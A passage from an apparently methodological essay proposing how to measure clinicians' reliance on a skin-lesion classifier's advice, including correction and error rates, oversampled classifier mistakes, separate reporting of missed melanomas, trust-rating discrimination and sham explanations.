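### Measurements for a better study

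Each clinician should record a diagnosis before and after seeing the advice, as the dermatologists did in that clinical study. Researchers can then calculate how often clinicians correct a wrong diagnosis after good advice and how often they abandon a right one after bad advice.

For example, a clinician might first diagnose 70 of 100 lesions correctly. Suppose the classifier is right about 24 of the 30 she got wrong, and she adopts its answer for 12 of those 24, a correction rate of 50%. It is wrong about 13 of the 70 she got right, and she adopts its answer for 4 of those 13, an error rate of 31%. She ends with 70 + 12 − 4 = 78 correct diagnoses. A good explanation would raise the correction rate without raising the error rate. Total agreement rises with either rate, so it cannot show which one changed.

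The study also needs more wrong diagnoses from the classifier. The 2024 study had 116 clinicians, and its interval for the change in agreement with mistakes was 12 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as much data. Researchers could include mistakes more often than they would normally occur, then use the separate values of R and W to calculate accuracy for a realistic p. But clinicians who notice many mistakes will stop following the classifier, which limits how many researchers can include.

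Researchers should report missed melanomas and false alarms separately, because a missed melanoma is usually far worse for the patient. They should also record whether the clinician would remove the lesion, as the 2024 study did.

Trust ratings would be more informative if researchers compared them between the classifier's correct and incorrect diagnoses. One suitable measure is the probability that a clinician rates a randomly chosen correct diagnosis higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that her ratings do not distinguish the two. Calculating this only for diagnoses she agreed with would remove the effect that agreement itself has on her trust.

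Finally, some clinicians should receive sham explanations, with criteria taken from a different lesion that had the same predicted diagnosis. The crossover design suggested earlier, with new lesions in each phase, would suit this comparison. If sham explanations raised trust and agreement as much as real ones, clinicians would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content.
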